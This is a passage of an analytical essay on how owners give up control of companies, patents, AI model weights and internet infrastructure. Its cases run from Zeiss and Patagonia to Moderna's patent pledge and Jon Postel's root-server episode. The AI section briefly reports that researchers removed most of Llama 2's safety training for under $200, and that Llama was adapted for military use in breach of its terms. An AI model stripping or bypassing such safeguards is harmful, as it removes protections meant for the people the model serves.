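A founder can separate votes from profits by giving voting shares to one body and non-voting shares to another. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which only two carry votes. If a trust holds those two and a charity holds the other 98, the trust chooses the whole board but has a claim on only 2 percent of the profits. The charity has a claim on the rest but can't dismiss directors who pay it too little.

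*Protecting Corporate Values* (Ho and Harding, 2025) argues that a trust protects a founder's aims better than a company charter does. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. However, its shareholders can vote to change the charter, and they generally have no legal duty to anyone when they do. Trustees must serve the trust's aims, and a careful lawyer can draft those aims so that nobody can legally change them.

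A founder keeps some influence by writing the charter and choosing the first board, and sometimes by reserving seats for descendants. Hansmann and Thomsen think that founders who use foundations want to control their companies "beyond the grave" (*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, 2018). In Denmark, giving a company to a foundation is irrevocable, and the first directors usually choose their own successors. Founders tend to make the gift late in their careers, so their heirs and later managers may lose more control than they do. There are limits to the power a founder can keep. Ho and Harding note that if the person who sets up a trust keeps the power to decide who gets its assets, a court may find that there was never a real trust.

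### Abbe gives away Zeiss

In 1866, the physicist Ernst Abbe began working with Carl Zeiss, an instrument maker in the German town of Jena. Abbe worked out how to design microscope lenses by calculation, and the company later built all its microscopes that way. He became a partner in 1875, and in 1884 he founded a glassworks with Zeiss, Zeiss's son Roderich and the chemist Otto Schott.

Abbe wanted the optical works to survive its owners. According to ABDO's *Zeiss Company History* (2019), he was thinking of a famous optical institute in Munich that was ruined when the heirs of its former manager, Joseph von Fraunhofer, divided his estate. A timeline by the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, the foundation Abbe created, shows he first planned to give his shares to the University of Jena, but legal obstacles prevented it. He set up the foundation in May 1889, five months after Zeiss died. In 1891 he transferred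 his own shares and Roderich Zeiss's to it, which made it the sole owner of the optical works and part owner of the glassworks. Schott gave it his shares in 1919.

After giving up ownership of the company, Abbe still decided the purpose of the foundation that now owned it. The founding deed had only 17 paragraphs, and he later wrote a detailed statute, which took effect in October 1896 and served as the constitution of both companies for more than a century. In 1900 he amended it to specify how the foundation would support the university. He also helped manage the optical works until 1903, two years before he died.

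The statute limited what later managers could do. It gave employees rights to pensions, paid leave and limited working hours, and set up a workers' committee to advise management. Managers had to disregard employees' ancestry, religion and political party. Profits that left the companies went mainly to science, and by 1904 the foundation was giving the University of Jena more money than the state did.

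### The statute under dictatorship and division

Abbe had given the government a role in supervising the foundation, and after 1933 the Nazis used that role to take control. They appointed a party loyalist, Julius Dietz, as foundation commissioner and rewrote the statute, removing the rule on tolerance. The companies' managers and Abbe's daughter, Grete Unrein, fought the changes, and the dispute ended in a lawsuit against the interior minister of Thuringia, the state that includes Jena. The old statute came back into force only in November 1945, after Germany's defeat.

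By then American troops had taken 122 key employees to the west, who started a new optical factory there. Soviet forces dismantled nearly all of the Jena works, and in 1948 the authorities in the Soviet zone seized both companies. The western managers had the foundation's legal seat moved to Heidenheim, in West Germany, while another Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung continued in Jena. From 1954 the eastern and western companies sued each other over the Zeiss name, and they did not agree on its worldwide use until 1971. The foundations and the core businesses reunited after the fall of the Berlin Wall.

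A charter can't stop a government from rewriting it or seizing the company. But Abbe's statute gave the western managers a legal basis for rebuilding the foundation, and none of them became the owner of Zeiss.

The statute later became too rigid for Zeiss and Schott, two large international companies. Managers and employees' representatives disagreed about how far they could change it, and a court in Stuttgart ruled that changes were possible under conditions set out in the statute. In 2004 the foundation turned the two into separate stock companies, which it wholly owned, and ended an arrangement that made each liable for the other's debts.

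Under the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's current rules (2021), two state science ministers appoint a three-person council that votes the foundation's shares. The foundation can sell shares in a company only if the company's survival is threatened and both ministers and the whole council agree. Most of the profits stay in the business. A company whose equity is more than 40 percent of its assets can pay the foundation at most 14 percent of its annual profit, and one whose equity is 20 percent or less cannot pay it anything.

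### Patagonia

Yvon Chouinard, the founder of Patagonia, and his family spent about two years looking for a new kind of owner. According to Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they considered passing the company to the next generation, selling it to a competitor or a private equity firm, listing it on the stock market, and selling it to employees.

On September 14, 2022, the Chouinard family announced that it had given Patagonia away. According to Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is "going purpose"* (2022), the Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, which made up 2 percent of the stock. The other 98 percent, which carried no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit. Patagonia expected to pay Holdfast a dividend of about $100 million a year. Fortune (2022) valued Holdfast's stake at about $3 billion.

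The family kept much of its control in practice. Fortune reported that family members and their closest advisers would oversee the trust, which approves appointments to Patagonia's board and changes to its charter. The family also kept its board seats and guides Holdfast's giving, and the chief executive stayed. Patagonia did not announce who would choose later trustees. Fifty by Fifty (2022), an employee-ownership initiative, welcomed the gift but pointed out that the trustees, whoever they are, will control the board.

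The Chouinards gave up a fortune and the right to sell the company for their own benefit, but they still help choose its directors. This is roughly the opposite of what Mark Pincus did when he gave up his majority at Zynga and kept his wealth. How much control the Chouinards have given up will depend on whether people outside their circle eventually choose the trustees.

### The tax criticism

Critics called the transfer a tax dodge. If Chouinard had sold Patagonia for $3 billion, he could have owed more than $700 million in capital gains tax, according to Accounting Today's *Patagonia billionaire who gave up company skirts $700M tax hit*. If he had left it to his children, they would have faced a 40 percent estate tax. Instead he owed $17.5 million in gift tax on the shares that went to the trust. Holdfast belongs to a class of nonprofits that can spend freely on politics, and gifts to them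 are exempt from gift tax. Axios' *The ultimate billionaire tax dodge* (2022) compared the transfer to Barre Seid's gift of the electronics maker Tripp Lite to the Marble Freedom Trust, a conservative group that immediately sold the company for $1.6 billion.

Chouinard's defenders reply that the family did not get richer. Rando (2022) explains that Chouinard would have owed the $700 million if he had sold the company, but he did not sell it. Donors to this class of nonprofit also get no income-tax deduction.

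The reply is convincing on the family's finances, but it doesn't address control. At a 40 percent tax rate, a bill of $17.5 million implies a taxable gift of about $44 million, and that gift gave the trust every vote in a company worth about $3 billion. By separating votes from profits, the family could pass control to a trust it guides and pay little tax.

### How foundation-owned companies perform

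Economists would expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because their directors earn nothing extra for good results and rarely lose their seats over bad ones. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012.

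| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Of companies alive at age 30, share gone by age 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Average equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Variation in the largest owner's stake (standard deviation) | 11.6 points | 15.0 points |

The 40-year figure overstates the advantage of foundation ownership. A founder typically sets up a foundation about 30 years after starting the company, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. The comparison from age 30 onward reduces this problem, and the gap remains large. Foundation-owned companies also had more stable ownership than family companies, but they were not significantly less likely to close or be taken over.

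Thomsen and colleagues warn that founders probably choose foundations for companies that already suit patient ownership. Patience may therefore lead to foundation ownership as well as result from it. They can't separate these two effects, and they did not test whether patience makes a company more profitable.

Foundation-owned companies seem to be about as profitable as others. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that they did slightly better than companies with other owners among the 300 largest in Denmark. *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies* (Thomsen and Hansmann, 2013) compared Nordic companies matched by size and industry, and found that foundation-owned ones had similar profitability, lower risk and slower growth. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that they performed somewhat worse financially than matched family companies.

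Even if foundation-owned companies are as profitable as others, the comparison may be misleading. Foreign buyers often take over successful Danish companies and remove them from the stock exchange, which lowers the average profitability of those that remain, while foundations usually refuse to sell. Foundations are also short of capital, because they could lose their majority by selling many new shares. They may therefore fund only their best projects, which raises average returns but leaves other worthwhile projects undone. The Carlsberg Foundation, an interested party, also funds some of the research, as its *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes.

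None of these studies measured whether a foundation held a company to a social purpose. A Danish foundation's main duty is often to preserve the business, so a company's survival for a century is little evidence of how trustees would act if profit and safety conflicted.

### Who supervises the trustees

In an ordinary company, shareholders who lose money can vote against the directors or sell to someone who will replace them. If a foundation holds a majority of the votes, other shareholders can't replace the directors in either way. The foundation's own directors also have little money at stake. Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish foundation directors earned about $13,000 a year on average, and that private parties generally have no right to sue them for mismanagement. This independence lets foundation directors put a purpose ahead of profit, but it also protects them if they neglect both.

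One remedy is to keep the foundation's board separate from the company's, so that directors are not judging their own work. Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 Danish companies and found that those with at most two directors on the foundation's board earned an average of 6.4 percent on their assets, compared with 3.8 percent for the rest. Returns were highest where the boards overlapped a little. This fits Aghion and Tirole's point about information, since a board with no link to the company may not know enough to challenge its managers.

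Hansmann and Thomsen think the difference is too large to be entirely an effect of separate boards. Profits may also lead to separation, for example, because a profitable company can more easily afford outside directors. But companies that scored well on a wider index of separation in 1998 earned more in the following decade, while high profits in 1998 did not predict a better score later. Boards overlapped at 17 Danish savings banks that became foundation-controlled companies after 1988, because the law required most of the foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board too. Only six of these banks survived to 2009, and parliament dropped the requirement in 2011.

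Public supervisors are another answer. Denmark's regulator can replace foundation directors for gross violations of the law or the charter, but it cannot intervene just because they run the company badly. American officials can have more influence. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick later concluded that the trust's control was inefficient, though Hansmann and Thomsen reply that Hershey did better than its industry over the surrounding four years. Public supervisors also have their own interests, and the government itself can be the danger, as it was for Zeiss after 1933.

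Abbe's foundation now relies partly on people inside the companies to protect its statute. The ministers can change the statute only if new conditions make a rule unworkable or if keeping it would plainly conflict with Abbe's intentions, and nobody may alter the foundation's purposes or the rules on amendments. Employees of Zeiss or Schott in Germany, members of either executive board, and descendants of Abbe living in Germany, to the third generation, can sue within a year to overturn a change, but they cannot claim damages. Thousands of people therefore have the right to defend the statute, but this right does not let them challenge a bad business decision.

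Purpose trusts use an enforcer to hold the trustees to the stated aim. The Cayman Islands, Guernsey and Jersey require one, while Bermuda leaves it optional, according to PAM Insight's *Patagonia puts purpose trusts in the spotlight*. A lawyer objects on JD Supra that when a trust has no beneficiaries, it is unclear to whom the enforcer owes duties, and that an enforcer without duties leaves the trust unenforceable in practice.

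Oregon's law on stewardship trusts, which Ho and Harding say Patagonia used, is meant to solve this by dividing the work among at least five people. A committee of three or more directs the trustee, who holds the votes and can refuse instructions that would seriously breach the trust's terms. At least one enforcer monitors both the committee and the trustee. All of them owe legal duties, and none may receive money the trust distributes. But unless the founder writes the trust differently, the committee can dismiss both the trustee and the enforcer.

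## Opening patents and standards to the public

An inventor can let everyone use a technology instead of choosing a trustee for it. A patent gives its owner the right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. Jonas Salk never patented his polio vaccine, and the physics laboratory CERN gave up its rights to the software that launched the World Wide Web. Tesla and Moderna kept their patents but promised not to enforce them, so both companies could more easily reverse their decisions.

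### Five legal routes

The table runs from the route that is hardest to reverse to the easiest.

| Route | What the owner does | Who can rely on it in court | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication without a patent | Describes the invention in public and never applies | Anyone | No |
| Public dedication | Files a document that ends the patent early | Anyone | No |
| Assignment | Transfers the patent to a university, charity or government | The new owner, but usually not the public | Only if the new owner agrees |
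| Free license | Gives permission on written terms | Users who keep to the terms | Depends on the terms |
| Patent pledge | Promises publicly not to enforce a patent it still owns | Users, if they can show consent, a contract or reliance | Sometimes |

Publishing a description of an invention prevents anyone else from later patenting the same thing, because patent law protects only new inventions. The inventor also loses the chance to patent it, immediately in most countries and after a year in the United States. Other people can still patent improvements.

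The owner of a US patent can dedicate it to the public under 35 U.S.C. 253. The owner signs a statement giving up all or the last part of the remaining term and records it at the Patent and Trademark Office. Anyone later accused of infringing the patent can point to that record. The owner loses more than royalties, because companies also keep patents to threaten a countersuit if a competitor sues them. This may be why companies that want to look generous usually prefer a pledge.

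The effect of assigning a patent depends on the new owner. The British Admiralty used Szilard's chain-reaction patent to keep the idea secret, while the University of Toronto used its insulin patents to spread production. A free license gives users more security than an assignment does, since they can show a court the written terms. For example, the Apache License, a common software license, gives users a patent license that is permanent unless they file a patent suit over the same software.

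Users of a pledged patent have the weakest position. They may not have signed or paid for anything, so they have to persuade a court that the promise was binding. They can argue promissory estoppel, a rule that can hold someone to a promise if another person reasonably relied on it and would suffer if it were broken. A company that later buys the patent may argue that the seller's promise does not bind it.

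### Insulin

In January 1922 a team at the University of Toronto gave a diabetic patient insulin extracted from animal pancreases. Frederick Banting, the surgeon who had begun the research, thought it unethical for a doctor to profit from a patent and at first kept his name off the application. He added it later because an American patent had to name the true inventors. In 1923 he, Charles Best and James Collip sold the university their patent rights for a dollar each.

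The team that discovered insulin applied for a patent mainly to stop anyone else from getting one. In 1922 the team told the university's president that it would publish the method, so that anyone could make the extract and nobody could monopolize it. Publication alone might not have been enough, because a company could have patented a better way of purifying insulin and shut out other makers.

The university could not make enough insulin itself, and for a time in 1922 Collip could not reproduce his own successful extract. The university gave the drug company Eli Lilly exclusive American rights for an experimental year in return for help with production. Lilly's chemists improved the purification method, and the company applied for a patent on the improvement. The university's Insulin Committee kept production open to other manufacturers by licensing them and having licensees share their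 patents on improvements. One early licensee was the Danish laboratory Nordisk, a forerunner of Novo Nordisk.

The committee also used the patents to control the quality of insulin, which can kill a patient if it is too strong and leave the disease untreated if it is too weak. Manufacturers had to submit samples for testing, and the university could withdraw the license of any manufacturer whose samples failed. Royalties paid for the testing and for further research. When the American patent expired in 1941, Congress required the Food and Drug Administration to test each batch instead.

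Banting and his colleagues gave up a fortune and transferred control of the insulin patents to a university that had its own laboratory and enough expertise to use that control. If they had dedicated the patents to the public, any company could have made insulin without permission, and no one would have had the power to inspect it until governments created that power.

### Salk's polio vaccine

On April 12, 1955, the day researchers announced that Salk's vaccine worked, the journalist Edward R. Murrow asked him on television who owned the patent. Salk said the people did, and asked, "Could you patent the sun?"

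The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity that paid for Salk's research, had already asked its lawyers whether the vaccine could be patented, and they doubted it. Salk had grown the polio virus by methods that other scientists had published and killed it with formaldehyde, so little of his work would count as new under patent law. It isn't clear whether the foundation wanted to earn money from a patent or to prevent someone else from getting one.

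Salk's remark is poor evidence that he gave up control of the vaccine, because he and the foundation probably had no patent rights to give up. He may well have been sincere, and he did not become rich from the vaccine. The more valuable gift was the foundation's money and the detailed instructions it gave drug companies for making the vaccine.

Within weeks, batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, turned out to contain live virus. They caused about 40,000 cases of polio. Most were mild, but about 200 children were paralyzed and ten died. The federal government had licensed the manufacturers and was responsible for checking their work. A patent holder that ran its own tests, as Toronto did, might have caught the problem, though the strength of Toronto's drug was easier to measure.

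### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed the three-point seat belt in 1959. It holds both the chest and the hips, and the wearer can fasten it with one hand. Volvo patented the design and let other carmakers use it for free.

Volvo gave up royalties on a real patent, so its sacrifice was clearer than Salk's, though the gift also strengthened its reputation for safe cars. Other carmakers still had to be convinced that the belt was worth fitting. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 Swedish accidents in which unbelted people had died at speeds as low as 12 miles an hour, but nobody wearing the belt had died below 60.

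Opening the patent did not get most drivers to wear seat belts. The United States required shoulder belts in the front seats of most new cars from 1968, yet only about one American in seven wore a belt in the early 1980s. Use rose after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984. Volvo could remove the legal obstacle to copying its design, but governments could require carmakers to install it and drivers to wear it.

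### CERN and the web

Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web while working at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. He asked CERN to let anyone use the software. On April 30, 1993, two CERN directors signed a statement that put a basic browser, a basic server and a library of shared code in the public domain. CERN gave up all its intellectual property rights in that code, so anyone could copy, change or sell it.

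CERN wanted people to adopt compatible ways of sharing information over networks, and it was not in the software business. Earlier in 1993, the University of Minnesota had said it would charge some users of Gopher, which competed with CERN's World Wide Web as a way to browse information on the internet. In response, many developers began to avoid Gopher, partly because they could not predict what the university would charge for next.

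The web grew from about 500 known servers in late 1993 to about 10,000 a year later. CERN's decision contributed by letting companies build on the web without asking for permission or worrying that CERN would later demand payment. The release of Mosaic, the first popular graphical browser, in 1993 also contributed.

Putting code in the public domain lets a company modify it and keep its version private. CERN therefore released a later version of its web software under an open license and kept the copyright, which gave it a legal basis for setting terms. Neither release settled who would decide how to change the web's shared rules.

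### Tesla's good-faith conditions

On June 12, 2014, Elon Musk announced that Tesla would not bring patent lawsuits against anyone who used its technology "in good faith". In *All Our Patent Are Belong To You*, Musk (2014) wrote that Tesla existed to speed the arrival of sustainable transport, and that using patents to block other electric cars would work against that goal. He also argued that Tesla's real competition was the enormous number of gasoline cars, and that talented engineers protected a company better than patents did.

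Tesla had a commercial reason to want more electric cars on the road. JD Supra's *Take Off Every Zig* pointed out that they would bring more charging stations and suppliers, which would help Tesla too. Musk said he was looking for "common sense and fairness", but the announcement did not define good faith. James Love, a patent attorney quoted in Fortune's *The one asterisk on Tesla's patent giveaway* (2014), said the good-faith clause gave the company some wiggle room.

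Tesla later published a more formal pledge, which it called irrevocable and binding on its successors. Under its terms, a company stops acting in good faith if it does any of the following:

- asserts any intellectual property right against Tesla, or helps someone else do so
- asserts a patent against another company over electric vehicle technology
- challenges one of Tesla's patents
- sells a product that imitates the design or appearance of a Tesla product

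Under these conditions, a large carmaker gives up much more than a start-up with no patents. Suppose a company with 10,000 patents uses a few of Tesla's. If Tesla then copies the company's patented engine part, battery process or software, the company can't sue without losing the pledge's protection. In practice, it has promised not to enforce any of its own patents against Tesla in exchange for using Tesla's.

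The formal text calls the pledge a "standstill", not a license or a waiver. If a company stops meeting the conditions, Tesla reserves the right to claim damages for the company's earlier use of the patents. A carmaker that has built a factory around Tesla's technology could therefore face a large bill over a dispute unrelated to that technology.

*Biting the Hand That Feeds You* (2016), a law review note about Musk's original announcement, concludes that the announcement probably was not an enforceable contract but that courts should treat it as one. It proposes that any conduct except suing Tesla for infringement should count as good faith. This condition would be narrower than those Tesla chose, making the pledge more useful to other carmakers while still letting Tesla defend itself.

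In November 2022, Tesla also published the design of its charging connector and invited other companies to use it. Ford and General Motors agreed to adopt it the following year. They could copy the plug from the published design, but Tesla kept control of the fast-charging network that made the connector attractive, so the carmakers still had to make agreements with Tesla for their customers to use those chargers.

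### Moderna's pandemic pledge

On October 8, 2020, the American biotechnology company Moderna said that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight the pandemic. It said it felt a special obligation to help end the pandemic quickly, and offered to license its patents for use afterwards. At that point, Moderna had never sold a product, and neither the United States nor Europe had authorized a COVID-19 vaccine.

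In 2021 Moderna sold $17.7 billion worth of vaccine. On March 7, 2022, the company replaced its earlier patent pledge with a narrower one, promising never to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents against companies making doses solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It said supply was no longer a barrier in other countries, where it expected companies to respect its intellectual property or pay for a license.

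In August 2022, Moderna began suing Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech in the United States and several European countries over their vaccine. Like Moderna's, it uses messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Moderna sought payment for sales after March 8, 2022, according to Klos (2025), in *Moderna and Freshfields triumph in Düsseldorf against BioNTech and Pfizer*. It did not try to take the vaccine off the market.

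Pfizer and BioNTech replied that the pledge had protected them until May 5, 2023, when the World Health Organization ended the global health emergency. The dispute therefore covered 14 months of sales of one of the best-selling drugs in history.

### What the courts decided the pledge meant

The British case produced the most detailed ruling. In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards of the High Court of England and Wales first rejected two of Moderna's attempts to narrow the pledge. Moderna argued that the pledge could not cover Pfizer and BioNTech because they were already developing their vaccine and thought they were using their own technology. The judge said it applied to anyone making vaccines to fight the pandemic. Moderna also argued that the pandemic had ended in Britain by July 2021, when the country had more vaccine than it needed. The judge thought that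 a pandemic could not end one country at a time and that the existence of a vaccine did not end it.

But Moderna had published the pledge as a press release, and the last paragraph contained a warning to investors that its stance on enforcing its patents was a "forward-looking statement", which was neither a promise nor a guarantee. American companies routinely add such warnings because a 1995 law protects them from some shareholder lawsuits when their predictions turn out wrong. Richards accepted that this was the warning's purpose, but he thought vaccine makers would also read it as reserving Moderna's right to change its mind.

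The judge found nothing else that made the pledge binding. There was no contract, because Moderna had made no offer and Pfizer and BioNTech had neither accepted one nor given anything in return. Moderna had not permanently waived its rights under American law either. Pfizer and BioNTech conceded that they had not relied on the pledge when they made their vaccine. The judge concluded that they had Moderna's consent from October 8, 2020, to March 7, 2022, and that Moderna could withdraw it without notice.

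Pfizer and BioNTech objected that a pledge Moderna could cancel at any time would not have removed any barrier to making vaccines. Richards answered that manufacturers could still infer from the pledge that Moderna would probably respond favorably if they asked for a written agreement. This is a much smaller benefit than the pledge seemed to offer, because a manufacturer would have to negotiate for security it thought it already had.

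In *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, Contreras (2024) welcomes the finding that the pledge had some legal force but criticizes the weight the judge gave to standard wording for investors. He thinks that wording almost certainly played no part in Moderna's original idea of the pledge. He also disagrees with the judge about reliance, arguing that even if Pfizer would have made the vaccine anyway, it would have set a different price had it known it would owe royalties.

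The judge's reading was reasonable, since the warning specifically mentioned enforcing patents. But Contreras has the better argument about the consequences. If companies can cancel pledges this way, manufacturers have good reason to ignore any pledge they have not turned into a contract. A small company that had built a factory because of Moderna's announcement might have had a stronger case than Pfizer, which had begun its work months before it.

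In March 2025 a court in Düsseldorf reached the same result, holding that Moderna's second press release had revoked the permission given in the first. Pfizer and BioNTech said they would appeal. In Britain they continued to argue that the patent itself was invalid, but lost in the Court of Appeal. The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal (*BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH and another v ModernaTX Inc and others*, 2025).

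American courts have not settled what the pledge meant. A judge in Massachusetts paused Moderna's lawsuit in April 2024 while the patent office reviewed two of the three patents involved, according to Big Molecule Watch's *Vaccine Patent Litigation*. Crowell & Moring's *USPTO Finds Claims of Two of Moderna's mRNA Patents Unpatentable* (2025) reports that the office's appeal board rejected every challenged claim in both patents in March 2025. Moderna appealed.

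Withdrawing its promise carried little legal risk for Moderna, and a successful vaccine had made its patents far more valuable. Other companies also began to enforce their vaccine patents after the emergency. Noonan (2026), in *A return to normalcy*, notes that none of them has asked a court to stop the sale of a vaccine, and sees this as a lasting effect of their earlier restraint. In 2026 Moderna itself cited a broken promise not to assert patents when it responded to a lawsuit from the German company CureVac, according to ip fray's *Moderna calls itself the "true innovator" in response to CureVac* (2026).

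### Measured effects of opening patents

In January 2005 IBM pledged not to enforce 500 patents against open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. It had received 3,248 American patents in 2004. IBM sold computers and services that ran on the open-source system Linux, so it stood to gain if more companies wrote software for it. It also kept the right to enforce the patents against anyone who sued over open-source software.

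Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2016) studied whether IBM's support led start-ups to release more open-source products. They compared parts of the software market before and after the pledge, based on how many of the opened patents were relevant to each part. More start-ups entered with open-source products where IBM had opened more relevant patents. The effect was larger where new software built heavily on earlier inventions and where a few companies owned most of the patents. This pattern would fit if fear of lawsuits had been keeping start-ups out. But IBM chose which patents to pledge and was also supporting open-source software in other ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of the legal promise.

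In 2010, IBM sent TurboHercules, a French company whose open-source software imitated IBM's mainframe computers, a list of patents that the software might infringe. Two of them were among the 500 that IBM had pledged not to use against open-source software. After critics accused IBM of breaking its pledge, the company said it would not sue open-source projects over the pledged patents. TurboHercules was still worried about the other patents on the list, which the pledge did not cover.

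In 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of America's telephones, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to a court order that it license all its existing patents, nearly 8,000, without royalties. They included patents on the transistor, which Bell's researchers had invented in 1947. The case is a useful comparison with voluntary releases because Bell could not choose to open only its least valuable patents. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared how often later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited closely matched patents from other owners.

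The order led to a lasting increase in inventions that built on Bell's patents, but only outside telecommunications. A 2017 version of the study put the overall increase at 17 percent and found that young and small companies accounted for most of it. Citations measure innovation imperfectly because many useful inventions are never patented. However, the matching makes it less likely that a general boom in electronics explains the difference.

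Bell still controlled the telecommunications market after it opened its patents. It bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric, so other manufacturers could legally copy a Bell switch but had almost nobody to sell it to. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that licensing alone could not end Bell's control of the industry.

### What the owner keeps

Owners who open a patent usually keep the knowledge needed to use it well. A patent must explain how to make the invention, but it rarely includes the small adjustments that engineers learn in a factory. In 2019 Toyota offered free use of nearly 24,000 patents on hybrid and electric vehicle technology until the end of 2030. It also offered to sell technical help to companies that used them, so a carmaker could use the patents for free and still depend on Toyota's engineers.

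Moderna's pledge didn't include help with manufacturing either. Scientists at Afrigen, a South African company working with the World Health Organization, made a small quantity of a similar vaccine by early 2022 without Moderna's help. They had to work out much of the process from public information, and they still needed to set up production and run clinical trials.

An owner who opens patents to the public still keeps the factories, brands and later patents, and so can charge for the next generation of the technology. The original insulin patents expired long ago, but three companies came to dominate the world market with newer forms of insulin and patented injection devices. If the field moves quickly, the old patents may be worth little by the time competitors have learned to use them.

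### AI models that anyone can download

An AI company that publishes a model's weights gives up more control over that model than Tesla or Moderna gave up over their inventions. Anyone with suitable computers can run the model, change it and pass on copies. The company can't see how people use those copies or switch them off. If it instead sells access to the model through its own computers, it can monitor use, block customers and replace the model.

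In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online, and Meta learned how hard they were to recall. In July 2023, it released Llama 2, which most businesses could use for free. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would spread power more widely and keep Meta from depending on a competitor's technology. He also said that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so it would lose less money by giving them away than a company like OpenAI would.

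Meta kept some legal control through its licenses. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out had to ask Meta for permission, which excluded its largest competitors. Users lost their license if they sued Meta over intellectual property in the model, a condition similar to Tesla's. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta also withheld the license from companies and individuals based in the European Union.

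Such terms are hard to enforce against someone who already has a copy. A patent owner can sue a factory that breaks its terms, but Meta may not know who is running a modified copy of Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to the military had adapted an early Llama model for military use, which Meta's terms prohibited. Users can also remove safety training. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of it from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

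Supporters of open weights point out that outsiders can examine the models, adapt them to local needs and keep using them if the developer raises prices or shuts down. Critics reply that nobody can withdraw a released model that turns out to be dangerous. Both arguments rest on the fact that the developer can no longer control how people use that version. Whether this is good depends on what the model can do. A published seat belt design carries little risk, but the uranium measurements of 1939 could have helped someone build a bomb.

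Other companies have released models on more generous terms. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT License, which lets people use and modify it for almost any purpose. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models under the Apache License. They were its first language models with downloadable weights since 2019, but it did not release the weights of its most capable models. Anthropic has sold access to its Claude models without publishing their weights.

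A company that releases a model on generous terms still keeps its training data, computers, staff and the right to withhold the next model. Meta began to use that right as its ambitions grew. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights, and said it hoped to open later versions. People who had downloaded Llama could keep using it, but Meta had never given them a right to later models.

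## Passing a shared system to a governing body

Some shared systems need someone to keep making decisions, so their holders can't release them and leave the rest to others, as CERN did with its web software. Computers on the internet have to use the same record of which machine each name refers to, and Python programs work reliably only if everyone uses the same definition of the language. A person or government that runs such a system can give it up only if another body takes over, and the transfer means little unless that body can say no to the former holder.

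The US government gave up its role in managing the internet's names and numbers in 2016, 18 years after promising to. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, gave up the final say over it in 2018 with one email.

### Jon Postel and the root servers

Computers on the internet find each other by number, and the domain name system translates names such as example.org into those numbers. It starts from the root zone, a file that lists every top-level domain, such as .org or .fr, and the machines that hold each domain's records. In 1998 thirteen root servers gave out this file. Network Solutions, a federal contractor, ran the server with the master copy, and the other twelve copied from it. Whoever controlled the master could delete a country's entry, and people would gradually become unable to reach its websites by name.

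Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had maintained the internet's lists of names and numbers for years. He ran the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) under a Defense Department contract, but his authority came mostly from other engineers' trust. The Internet Hall of Fame calls him the network's primary administrator.

In late January 1998, Postel asked the operators of other root servers to copy the file from his machine instead of the one at Network Solutions. Tech Monitor reported that five servers switched, while the Internet Hall of Fame puts the number at eight. Internet users noticed nothing, because both machines held the same data. Postel had told neither Network Solutions nor the government. Ira Magaziner, President Bill Clinton's internet adviser, had an angry phone call with him, and Postel soon reversed the change. Becky Burr, a Commerce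 Department official, complained that he had acted "without consultation with the United States government" (Donelan, 2003, *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core*).

Postel called it a test. In the mailing-list discussion *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, his colleague Dave Crocker defended him, saying that Network Solutions might have broken away with the master copy and that Postel needed to know whether the internet could route around it. In the same discussion, Craig Simon cited a taped interview in which Magaziner said Postel had suggested the word "test" to save face. Wolff (2000), in *Recent Attacks*, remembered the episode as a demonstration that Postel had practical as well as official authority. A French post, *DNS root takeover*, draws the opposite lesson, that the government proved stronger than the "internet community".

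These readings can be reconciled. Postel could move the servers because their operators trusted him, and the government could make him move them back because it paid for his work and had lawyers. He had real authority over the root, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but only while the government tolerated it.

### ICANN's first sixteen years

In June 1998 the Clinton administration promised to let the private sector take over the system, rather than give it to a national regulator or a United Nations agency. That autumn Postel and others set up the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit in California. Postel died in October, after heart surgery, as the new body was forming.

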